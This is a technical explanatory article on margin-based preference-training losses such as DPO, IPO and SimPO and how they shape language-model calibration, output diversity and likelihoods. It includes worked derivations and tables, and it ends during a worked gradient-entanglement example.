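# Margin-based preference objectives and their effects on model calibration and diversity

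## Likelihoods, preference pairs, calibration and diversity

Margin-based preference objectives are loss functions for training language models on human preferences. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The loss depends on the responses mainly through the likelihood gap, which is the log-probability the model gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. Training widens this gap. The best-known of these objectives is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

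The gap between two responses does not determine how likely either one is. This matters because calibration (the agreement between a trained model's probabilities and observed frequencies) and output diversity (how much its samples for the same prompt differ) depend on the whole probability distribution rather than on this gap alone.

### From logits to the likelihood of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes one real number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these numbers into what Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe as a distribution over the vocabulary. The softmax function does the conversion. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

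p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now raise the first logit to 3. The other two probabilities drop to 0.11 and 0.04, although their own logits have not changed. All tokens share one denominator, and no token's probability can move alone.

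The model writes a response y to a prompt x one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The likelihood of the whole response is the product of these conditional probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) × π(y_2|x, y_1) × … × π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 have a likelihood of 0.04, the product of the three. Over a long response, the product becomes too small for a computer to store. A thousand tokens at 0.4 each come to about 10^−398, and ordinary double-precision numbers go down only to about 10^−308. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is about −916 for those thousand tokens and is also easier to differentiate. The sum depends on length, since each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long response usually has a lower log-likelihood than a short one of the same quality.

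### Learning from comparisons

After pre-training, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-likelihood of good example responses. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, point out that most datasets have only one target response per prompt. A model trained on them learns to give plausible responses a fairly high probability, but the data don't show which of two plausible responses is better.

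Preference pairs supply that comparison. The usual way to turn them into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r and that people prefer response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. This is a softmax over two items. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 1.39 gives 0.80. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. The model also assumes one reward function for everybody, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that this assumption often skews a trained model towards the majority's taste.

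Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts r, by maximum likelihood on the annotators' choices. They then train the language model, or policy, to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the text it was fitted on, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

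Training directly on pairs starts from the known solution of this problem. The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula it cancels. What remains is the implied preference probability:

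P(chosen preferred) = σ(β × [gap under the policy − gap under the reference model])

DPO trains the policy to raise this probability on the annotated pairs. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no new text during training. Other margin-based losses also use the gap but treat it differently, and some drop the reference model.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

In theory, RLHF and direct training find the same policy, but Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that this requires data covering all responses and unlimited computation. With finite data, the source of the responses matters.

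A preference pair is on-policy if the model being trained generated both responses with its current parameters, and off-policy if the responses came from other models, people or an earlier version of the same model. The original DPO recipe samples pairs from the reference model and labels them once, so the pairs are on-policy at the first step and become less so with every update. Many users instead use a public dataset of responses generated by other models.

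Off-policy pairs can make training less stable. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter summarization model with a margin loss. When they used human comparisons of other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. When they used pairs sampled from their own fine-tuned model and ranked by a second network, training converged. The two runs differed much less in the quality of their best checkpoints, whose summaries the ranking network ranked above the human-written ones 83% of the time in the first run and 86% in the second.

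Off-policy data sometimes work better than on-policy data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, gave several models one round of DPO and measured the change in their win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from on-policy pairs and 3.1 from off-policy ones. Zephyr-7B, which was much weaker at the start, gained 5.6 points from on-policy pairs and 12.7 from off-policy ones. In a second round, following the off-policy one, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from on-policy pairs and 3.0 from off-policy ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early in alignment and good ones later. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for fresh samples. It proves that a learner restricted to samples from the starting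 model can face an exponentially larger overhead than one that resamples during training, provided the resampling learner uses large enough batches.

Tajwar and colleagues call any update that lowers the likelihood of particular responses a "negative gradient". DPO has a negative gradient but no on-policy sampling. SFT on the chosen responses alone has neither, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, has both. A side effect of ordinary DPO may therefore come from the negative gradient, the off-policy data or the two together.

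### Three ways to widen a gap

Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10, while all other possible responses share the remaining 0.70. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but large ones make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The chosen response is twice as likely as the rejected one, a log-probability gap of log 2 = 0.69. Training then makes it eight times as likely, a gap of log 8 = 2.08. Here β = 1 and the starting model is the reference. Three quite different outcomes are consistent with the new gap.

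| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Likelihood gap | Implied preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Chosen rises | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0.80 |
| Only rejected falls | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.775 | 2.08 | 0.80 |
| Both fall | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.08 | 0.80 |

A loss that depends only on the gap has the same value in the last three rows. But the model in the bottom row produces the chosen response less than half as often as it did before training, and 91% of its output is text that no annotator compared. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's likelihood while the preference loss improves.

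### What calibration means

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration for classifiers: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. To measure departures from this, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

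|B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, conf is their mean confidence, and n is the total number of predictions across all bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine predictions by a classifier that labels animals as cats, dogs or toads. With bins of width 0.2, only three bins contain predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | Weighted by share |
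|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.104, where a perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident. It is slightly underconfident in the middle bin, but ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

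ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Sorting the same nine predictions into bins of width 0.1 raises it to about 0.18. A low ECE also does not imply a good model. Pavlovic describes a classifier that has an ECE of zero because it answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time, on a dataset in which 70% of the animals are cats.

In a preference-trained language model, calibration can refer to two different probabilities. The first is the implied preference probability, which is calibrated if, among pairs where this probability is 0.8 for one response, people prefer that response about 80% of the time. The second is the model's confidence in a factual answer, which is checked against an answer key instead of human votes. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, calculate this confidence on multiple-choice questions by dividing the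 probability of each answer letter by the total for all four letters. If A has probability 0.36 and the four letters together have 0.60, the model's confidence in A is 0.6. Good calibration on human votes does not guarantee good calibration on facts, because the two concern different outputs and different data.

Even when an implied preference probability is calibrated to people's votes, it is a poor guide to how often the model writes each response. Suppose people prefer one response four to one, and β is 0.1. For the implied probability to reach the correct 0.8, the ratio between the two likelihoods must grow by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. If the responses started out equally likely, the policy will then almost never write the one that a fifth of people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a policy favours a response by more than the share of people who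 prefer it. In this example, the collapse follows from the formula even when training reaches the optimum exactly.

The literature also uses "calibration" in a third sense. In "sequence likelihood calibration" (SLiC), which Zhao, Khalman and colleagues proposed in 2022 and SLiC-HF later applied to human preferences, it means adjusting a model so that its better outputs get higher likelihoods than its worse ones. Only the ranking matters, so likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.05 satisfy it as well as 0.4 and 0.3 do, and they need not match any observed frequency. The "calibration loss" in these papers is a margin-based loss, and a model that does well on it may still have a high ECE.

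### Entropy and output diversity

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token: H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i. It is zero when one token has all the probability. For the three-token example with logits 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.83, while the maximum, reached when all three tokens are equally likely, is 1.10. Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole responses. There are too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate it by averaging the negative log-likelihoods of sampled responses. It equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a sampled response, so it tends to grow with length.

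Entropy is computed over strings, regardless of their meaning, so a model that divides its probability among twenty paraphrases of one answer has high sequence entropy even though it offers only one answer. Studies of output diversity therefore compare samples. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) draw 16 responses per prompt and apply several measures to them.

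Their lexical measure counts distinct n-grams (runs of one to five tokens) and divides by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary, which corrects for length. To measure variety in meaning rather than wording, they convert each response into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and average the cosine distance over all pairs. A value near 0 means the responses say nearly the same thing. The Vendi score uses the same vectors to estimate an effective number of different responses. It is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one. Sixteen identical responses score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If eight responses share one meaning and the other eight share an unrelated meaning, the score is 2 and the mean embedding distance is 0.53.

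Lexical and semantic measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, with a fully post-trained version on creative-writing prompts. Lexical diversity, measured by n-grams, more than tripled from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

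The semantic measures also have limits. Embedding distance and the Vendi score are computed from the same vectors, so agreement between them is weak confirmation, and neither identifies which viewpoints have disappeared. Both also include variation that comes from mistakes. The Olmo base model gets only 56% of its attempts right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and some of the variety in its responses comes from wrong answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compute the distance among only the correct responses.

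## How preference losses set the gap between two responses

Margin-based losses differ in how they rescale the two log-probabilities and in the function they apply to the difference. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the family as

loss = m(h_w(log π(y_w|x)) − h_l(log π(y_l|x)))

Here y_w is the chosen response (w for "winner"), y_l is the rejected one ("loser"), h_w and h_l are the rescalings, and m is the outer function. Some losses in this family add a separate term that raises the likelihood of a good response. The outer function matters most for calibration because it determines the gap at which the loss stops falling and whether that gap carries any information about how many people preferred the chosen response.

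### Six losses

Let g be the likelihood gap and g_ref the same gap under the reference model. Let ḡ be the length-normalized gap, in which each log-probability is first divided by the number of tokens in its response. Six widely used losses for a single preference pair follow.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Role of β | Reference model | Length normalization | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
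| DPO | −log σ(β(g − g_ref)) | scales the gap | yes | no | none |
| IPO | (g − g_ref − 1/(2β))² | sets the target | yes | not in the original | 1/(2β) |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − g) − λ log π(target text) | absent | no | no | δ |
| RRHF | max(0, −ḡ) − log π(best response) | absent | no | yes | none |
| CPO | −log σ(βg) − log π(chosen) | scales the gap | no | no | none |
| SimPO | −log σ(βḡ − γ) | scales the gap | no | yes | γ |

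The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the implied preference probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) introduces identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithm with the squared distance from the gap to a fixed target. SLiC-HF uses a hinge, which falls linearly as the gap grows and is zero once the gap reaches δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares several responses to each prompt and sums a hinge without a margin over all the pairs that a reward function can order.

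Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) began in machine translation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) avoid the memory and time a second model requires by replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution, which cancels out of the formula. They prove that the resulting loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference model matches the preferred data perfectly. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also drops the reference model and adds length normalization and a target margin.

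The losses in the table use the coefficient β in two ways. In DPO, CPO and SimPO, β multiplies the gap before the logistic function is applied. In IPO, it sets the target for the gap, and a smaller β makes that target larger. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) notes that lowering β therefore shrinks the updates of a DPO-style loss but enlarges IPO's first updates, which are proportional to 1/β.

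When a preference loss uses a reference model, as DPO does, it depends only on how far the gap between the two responses has moved from the reference model's gap. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected response a thousand times the probability of the chosen one. DPO can reach a low loss by cutting that ratio to ten, which still leaves the rejected response more likely. This happens often. Meng and colleagues found that, among the training pairs that a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards ranked correctly, almost half had a chosen response with a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one.

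The four losses without a reference model act on the gap itself and need another way to keep the policy from drifting. SLiC-HF, RRHF and CPO use a supervised term. In SLiC-HF, the target text for this term is either the response from the fine-tuning dataset or the best-ranked sample, and the two choices gave similar results. SimPO has no supervised term. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate and varied data. They measured a fairly low divergence from the starting model, but acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

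Length normalization changes the units, so the margins in the table are not comparable. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the scaled gap equals the target margin when the average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. For two responses of 100 tokens each, that is a total log-likelihood gap of 50, which makes the chosen response about 5 × 10^21 times as likely as the rejected one. SLiC-HF's margin of 1 applies to whole responses and corresponds to a ratio of 2.7. The original version of IPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, while the widely used TRL software library averages them. According to Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, IPO's inventors later found that averaging works better.

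### The gap that minimizes each loss

Suppose that a fraction p of annotators prefer response A to response B, and that the training data contain the pair in both orders, with A as the chosen response in a fraction p of cases and B in the rest. Suppose also that training can set the gap between A and B to any value without affecting other pairs, and leave the supervised terms aside. If z is the score of A minus the score of B, and L(z) is the loss when A is the chosen response, the average loss is

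p L(z) + (1 − p) L(−z)

For the logistic loss, L(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)). Setting the derivative to zero gives p σ(−z) = (1 − p) σ(z), and since σ(z)/σ(−z) = exp(z), the minimum lies at

z = log(p/(1 − p)), or equivalently σ(z) = p

At the minimum of the preference loss, the implied preference probability equals p, the true share of votes for A. In DPO, z is β(g − g_ref), so the log-likelihood gap g must move by log(p/(1 − p))/β from its reference value. CPO's preference term is smallest when the gap itself equals log(p/(1 − p))/β. Its supervised term alone is smallest when the model writes A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, which makes the gap log(p/(1 − p)). At β = 0.1, the preference term is therefore smallest at a gap ten times as large as the one that minimizes the supervised term.

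At p = 1 the logistic loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows. This case is common because many datasets contain each pair only once, in one order. DPO's implicit reward then tends to infinity and the KL constraint becomes ineffective, according to the argument that led to IPO, as summarized in *SLIME* (2026). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that RLHF's separately learned reward function was itself a source of regularization, which DPO removes. The loss function does not limit the gap, but gaps stay finite in practice because training stops after finitely many steps and similar pairs with opposite labels share the same network weights.

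IPO does supply one. Write h for g − g_ref and c for the target 1/(2β). The average loss is p(h − c)² + (1 − p)(−h − c)², and its derivative is zero at

h = (2p − 1)c = (2p − 1)/(2β)

The gap grows linearly with p and reaches 1/(2β) when everyone prefers A. The objective from which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive IPO gives the same gap. It maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty, and its solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(win probability/β). If the comparison policy draws A and B equally often, A wins with probability 1/4 + p/2 and B with probability 1/4 + (1 − p)/2. The difference is (2p − 1)/2, and dividing it by β gives a gap of (2p − 1)/(2β).

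*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO as setting one uniform target, a scaled gap of 1/2, for every pair in the dataset. This is accurate for each labelled example, but when annotators disagree about a pair, some examples have a target of +1/2 and others −1/2, and the squared loss is minimized at their weighted average. If each pair has only one label, IPO sets the same target for a pair that people would split 55 to 45 on as for one with an obvious winner. IPO also limits only the gap, not the likelihood of either response, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out.

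The hinge loss, by contrast, is smallest at the same gap, z = δ, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. Between −δ and δ, the average loss is δ + (1 − 2p)z, which falls as z rises whenever p is above one half. Beyond δ, examples where A was chosen have zero loss, while the loss on examples where B was chosen keeps rising. In RRHF, δ is zero, so the ranking term is smallest when A and B have equal likelihoods per token, even if nine in ten annotators prefer A. This seldom matters in RRHF's own setting, because its reward function gives each pair a single order.

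The table compares the gap that minimizes each loss when β = 0.1 and δ = 1. The DPO and IPO values are changes from the reference model's gap, and the RRHF values are gaps per token.

| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | unbounded | 5.0 | 1 or more | 0 or more |

### What a target margin does to the implied probability

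SimPO combines the logistic function with a target margin. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(γ − z)), with z = βḡ, and at the minimum

p σ(γ − z) = (1 − p) σ(γ + z)

Substituting u = exp(z) and clearing the fractions turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)u² + exp(γ)(1 − 2p)u − p = 0

With γ = 0, the positive solution is u = p/(1 − p), as before, so for p = 0.7 the implied preference probability u/(1 + u) is 0.70. With γ = 1, u rises to 4.18 and the implied probability to 0.81. With γ = 2, the implied probability is 0.91. The table gives the implied probability for other levels of agreement.

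| Share preferring A | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

These numbers come from calculations rather than measurements, and they assume that scores are unconstrained, the data contain both orders of each pair in their true proportions, and training reaches the exact minimum. With γ in the range Meng and colleagues recommend, a 70% preference would then become an implied probability between 0.75 and 0.86.

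The distortion arises because the offset always counts against the response that won. Meng and colleagues write the probability that the chosen response wins as σ(z − γ), and note that such an offset is called "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models. A real home advantage is assigned to one team before the match, so it raises that team's chance of winning and lowers the other's by the same amount, and the two probabilities still sum to one. SimPO instead subtracts γ whichever response wins. For two equally good responses and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 27% chance of beating the other, leaving 46% assigned to neither outcome.

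DPO's formula has an offset in the same place, equal to β times the reference model's gap. This offset causes no distortion because the reference model's gap changes sign when A and B swap places.

A target margin does not erase the information about p, as the hinge does. The gap still grows with p, and solving the quadratic for p gives

p = u(u + exp(γ)) / (u² + 2exp(γ)u + 1)

Anyone who knows γ could in principle convert SimPO's scaled gap back into a share of votes. Passing the gap through the ordinary logistic function, as one would for DPO, gives the wrong share.

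### Which losses permit probability estimates

Statisticians call a loss proper if its expected value is smallest when the stated probability equals the true one. The logistic loss is proper if the stated probability is σ(z), and IPO's squared loss is proper if it is p = 1/2 + β(g − g_ref). Applying the logistic function to IPO's scaled gap, β(g − g_ref), would give the wrong probability, since even a unanimous preference would come out as σ(1/2), or 0.62. The hinge loss has no conversion from gap to probability, because the same gap minimizes its expected value for every true p between one half and one.

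This failure has a known connection with sparseness, a property that engineers often like. Kernel classifiers such as support vector machines are often sparse, meaning that only some of the training examples, the support vectors, affect the final classifier. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) shows that sparseness does not occur when the conditional probabilities can be estimated unambiguously, and works out the trade-off for a family of convex losses. Its theorems concern kernel classifiers with growing amounts of data, not language models, but the flat part of SLiC-HF's hinge plays the same role. A pair whose gap exceeds δ has no further influence through the ranking term, so beyond δ the gap cannot reflect how one-sided the votes were.

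A proper loss also does not guarantee a calibrated model. Its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true preference probabilities, but training may stop before reaching that minimum or, with one label per pair, keep widening the gap between the two responses toward a minimum at infinity.

### The case for a target margin

Margins may distort probabilities, but in classification, a wider margin between classes often improves accuracy on new data. Meng and colleagues applied this idea to preference pairs. They tested it by removing one component of SimPO at a time and measuring length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The "Base" model was a Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned themselves, and the "Instruct" model was an off-the-shelf chat version, which they then trained on pairs of its own responses.

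| Training loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

The margin added 4.7 points in the Base setting and only 1.2 in the Instruct setting. The settings differ in both the starting model and the source of the pairs, so the results don't show why the gain was smaller in the Instruct setting. Length normalization had a much larger effect than the margin in both settings.

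Meng and colleagues also varied the margin γ. As γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins spread out the distribution of reward differences and lowered the average log-likelihood of chosen responses. Meng and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they suspect a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping "a well-calibrated likelihood", which they leave to future work.

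Not every preference loss benefits from a margin. RRHF's ranking loss is based on a summarization loss whose margin grew with the distance between two candidates in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues removed it because RRHF worked well without it and tuning the margin took time.

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for margins. Training minimizes a smooth loss as a stand-in for the ranking error, the share of pairs a model puts in the wrong order. Mohri and Zhong ask whether a low loss guarantees a low ranking error when the models come from a restricted class, such as neural networks.

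The negative result holds because, for any ε > 0, some prompt has two responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. On a dataset containing only this pair, a model that gives all responses the same score has a loss of log 2. No other model in the class does noticeably better, so the equal-score model's excess loss is close to zero. But its ranking error is 1, because a tie counts as an error in the proof. Therefore, no general bound on excess ranking error in terms of excess loss can guarantee a value below 1.

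A margin removes this case. If every model in the class kept every pair at least γ apart, the excess ranking error could be at most the excess logistic loss divided by βγ. But Mohri and Zhong concede that a continuous network cannot meet this condition if its preference between two responses ever changes with the prompt, because the score difference has to pass through zero on the way. They therefore put the margin into the loss, as SimPO does, and prove a weaker bound. For β = 1 it reads

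excess ranking error ≤ (excess shifted loss) / log(1 + exp(γ)) + A

Raising γ from 0 to 2 lowers the factor in front of the excess loss from 1.44 to 0.47. The drawback of the margin is the last term, A, which measures how far even the best model in the class falls short of the margin, expressed as ranking error.

The bound's usefulness depends on A. A goes to zero when the data are finite, the labels never contradict one another, and the model can scale up its scores without limit. But Mohri and Zhong prove that plain DPO is also consistent under those conditions, since the model can make every gap arbitrarily wide.

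When annotators disagree, A stays above zero. If 70% of annotators agree on each pair, with β = 1 and free scores, minimizing the shifted loss gives A = 0.54 at γ = 1 and 0.49 at γ = 2. Ranking such a pair wrongly raises the ranking error from 0.3 to 0.7, an excess of only 0.4, so the bound rules out no ranking error. With 90% agreement and γ = 1, A is 0.29 and the largest possible excess is 0.8, so the bound is informative. Plain logistic loss with free scores already ranks both kinds of pair correctly, because its minimum lies at the true log-odds. The theorem supports using margins when annotators largely agree but the model has trouble separating the responses. It gives no reason to widen the gap on contested pairs, where a margin most distorts the implied probability.

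### Margins that vary from pair to pair

A fixed margin is hard to justify for two responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong's method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), subtracts τΔ from DPO's scaled gap, where τ is a constant and Δ measures how different the two responses are. Δ can be, for example, the distance between their embeddings. The margin therefore grows with the difference in meaning, from almost zero for near-synonyms to a large value for unrelated answers.

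The SA-DPO paper trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured how often each model ranked test pairs correctly. SA-DPO reached 79.0% on pairs of dissimilar responses, against 78.0% for SimPO and 76.6% for DPO. On the subset the paper calls hard and ambiguous, SA-DPO reached 70.0%, SimPO 65.0% and DPO 59.0%. In a second experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time. The paper also reports the share of test pairs that exceeded a target margin, which was 72.3% for SA-DPO, 63.0% for SimPO and 58.0% for DPO. These experiments measure order, separation or quality, but they do not test calibration because none compares an implied probability with a share of votes.

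Mohri and Zhong built 100 pairs of responses that differ in wording but not in meaning and trained on them with both DPO and SA-DPO. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 with a scaled gap of about 1.70, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 with a gap of about 6.32, which they count as stable convergence. The logistic function converts these gaps to implied preference probabilities of 0.85 for DPO and 0.998 for SA-DPO. If people would choose between such responses more or less at random, the right probability is near 0.5, and SA-DPO is further from it than DPO.

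Distance in meaning is also a poor proxy for agreement among annotators. Two answers to a political question may differ widely in meaning and split annotators evenly, and SA-DPO would give that pair one of its largest margins. Mohri and Zhong suggest that their framework could assign lower margins to controversial pairs, but the version of SA-DPO they tested uses only the distance between responses. They also propose a margin proportional to the difference between a teacher model's rewards for the two responses, which would be small when neither response is clearly better. This reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Even with a margin equal to the true log-odds, the quadratic above turns a 70% preference into an implied probability of 79%.

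Other methods change the margin during training. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) replaces the constant γ_0 in the common loss −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ_0) with a dynamic margin, where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. α-DPO computes an offset for each pair from the current policy and the reference model, so the same pair can have a different margin early and late in training. For all of these methods, the effect on the implied probability depends on whether the offset changes sign when the two responses swap places. If it does, it acts like DPO's reference gap and only shifts the starting point. If it always counts against the labelled winner, it distorts the probability by an amount that now differs from pair to pair, so a single correction formula no longer works for the whole dataset.

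*SP^2DPO* (2026) varies β across pairs and leaves the margin unchanged. Before training, it assigns each pair a fixed β based on a semantic analysis of how informative the pair is. If both orders of a pair have the same β, the logistic loss is still smallest where the implied preference probability equals p. With a larger β, a smaller change in the likelihood gap then represents the same share of votes.

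## Why widening the gap can lower both likelihoods

The same network computes the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, so a parameter change that lowers one usually affects the other too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this "gradient entanglement." They derive it from a single step of gradient descent and give conditions under which the two likelihoods move in opposite directions, both fall, or both rise.

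Whether it is harmful for both likelihoods to move in the same direction depends on the data. If a person or a stronger model wrote the chosen response, developers want the trained model to produce it more often, and lowering both likelihoods works against that. If the rejected response is unsafe, raising both is worse, because the model becomes more likely to write the unsafe response even as the loss improves. When both responses are samples from a model still in training, it is less clear that the chosen one should become more likely.

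### One step of DPO

The gradient of a quantity is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the quantity changes as each parameter increases. Let a be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and b the gradient of the rejected response's. Their inner product a·b, the sum of the products of matching entries, is large and positive when the parameter changes that raise one log-probability also raise the other. The squared length of a is ‖a‖² = a·a.

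DPO's loss for one pair is −log σ(z), where z = β(g − g_ref) is the scaled gap. The derivative of this loss with respect to z is −σ(−z). The gradient of z is β(a − b), because the reference model's gap is a constant. Gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the parameters by

Δθ = C(a − b), with C = ηβσ(−z)

The factor C is always positive, so it affects the size of the step but not its direction. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that σ(−z) starts at 1/2 for every pair when training begins from the reference model, and shrinks as the gap grows.

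For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with Δθ. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and it gives

change in chosen log-probability ≈ C(‖a‖² − a·b)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C(a·b − ‖b‖²)

In the first formula, ‖a‖² is the increase from training on the chosen response, and a·b is the decrease from pushing down the rejected one. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the change in the gap, C‖a − b‖², which is never negative. A small enough step therefore widens the gap whenever the two gradients differ, but whether each response's likelihood rises or falls depends on the inner product.

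| Inner product a·b | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² | rises | falls |
| Above ‖a‖² but below ‖b‖² | falls | falls further |
| Above ‖b‖² but below ‖a‖² | rises further | rises |

The chosen response's likelihood cannot fall while the rejected one's rises. That would require the inner product of their log-likelihood gradients to exceed both squared gradient lengths. But an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, which is at most the larger of their squares.

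Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 5. In a two-parameter model, a = (2, 0) and b = (2.5, 1.66) fit these values. The update then points along a − b = (−0.5, −1.66), which lowers the first parameter, the only one that affects the chosen response. In units of C, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4, so the gap grows by 3 while both responses become less likely. The table compares this case with two variations.

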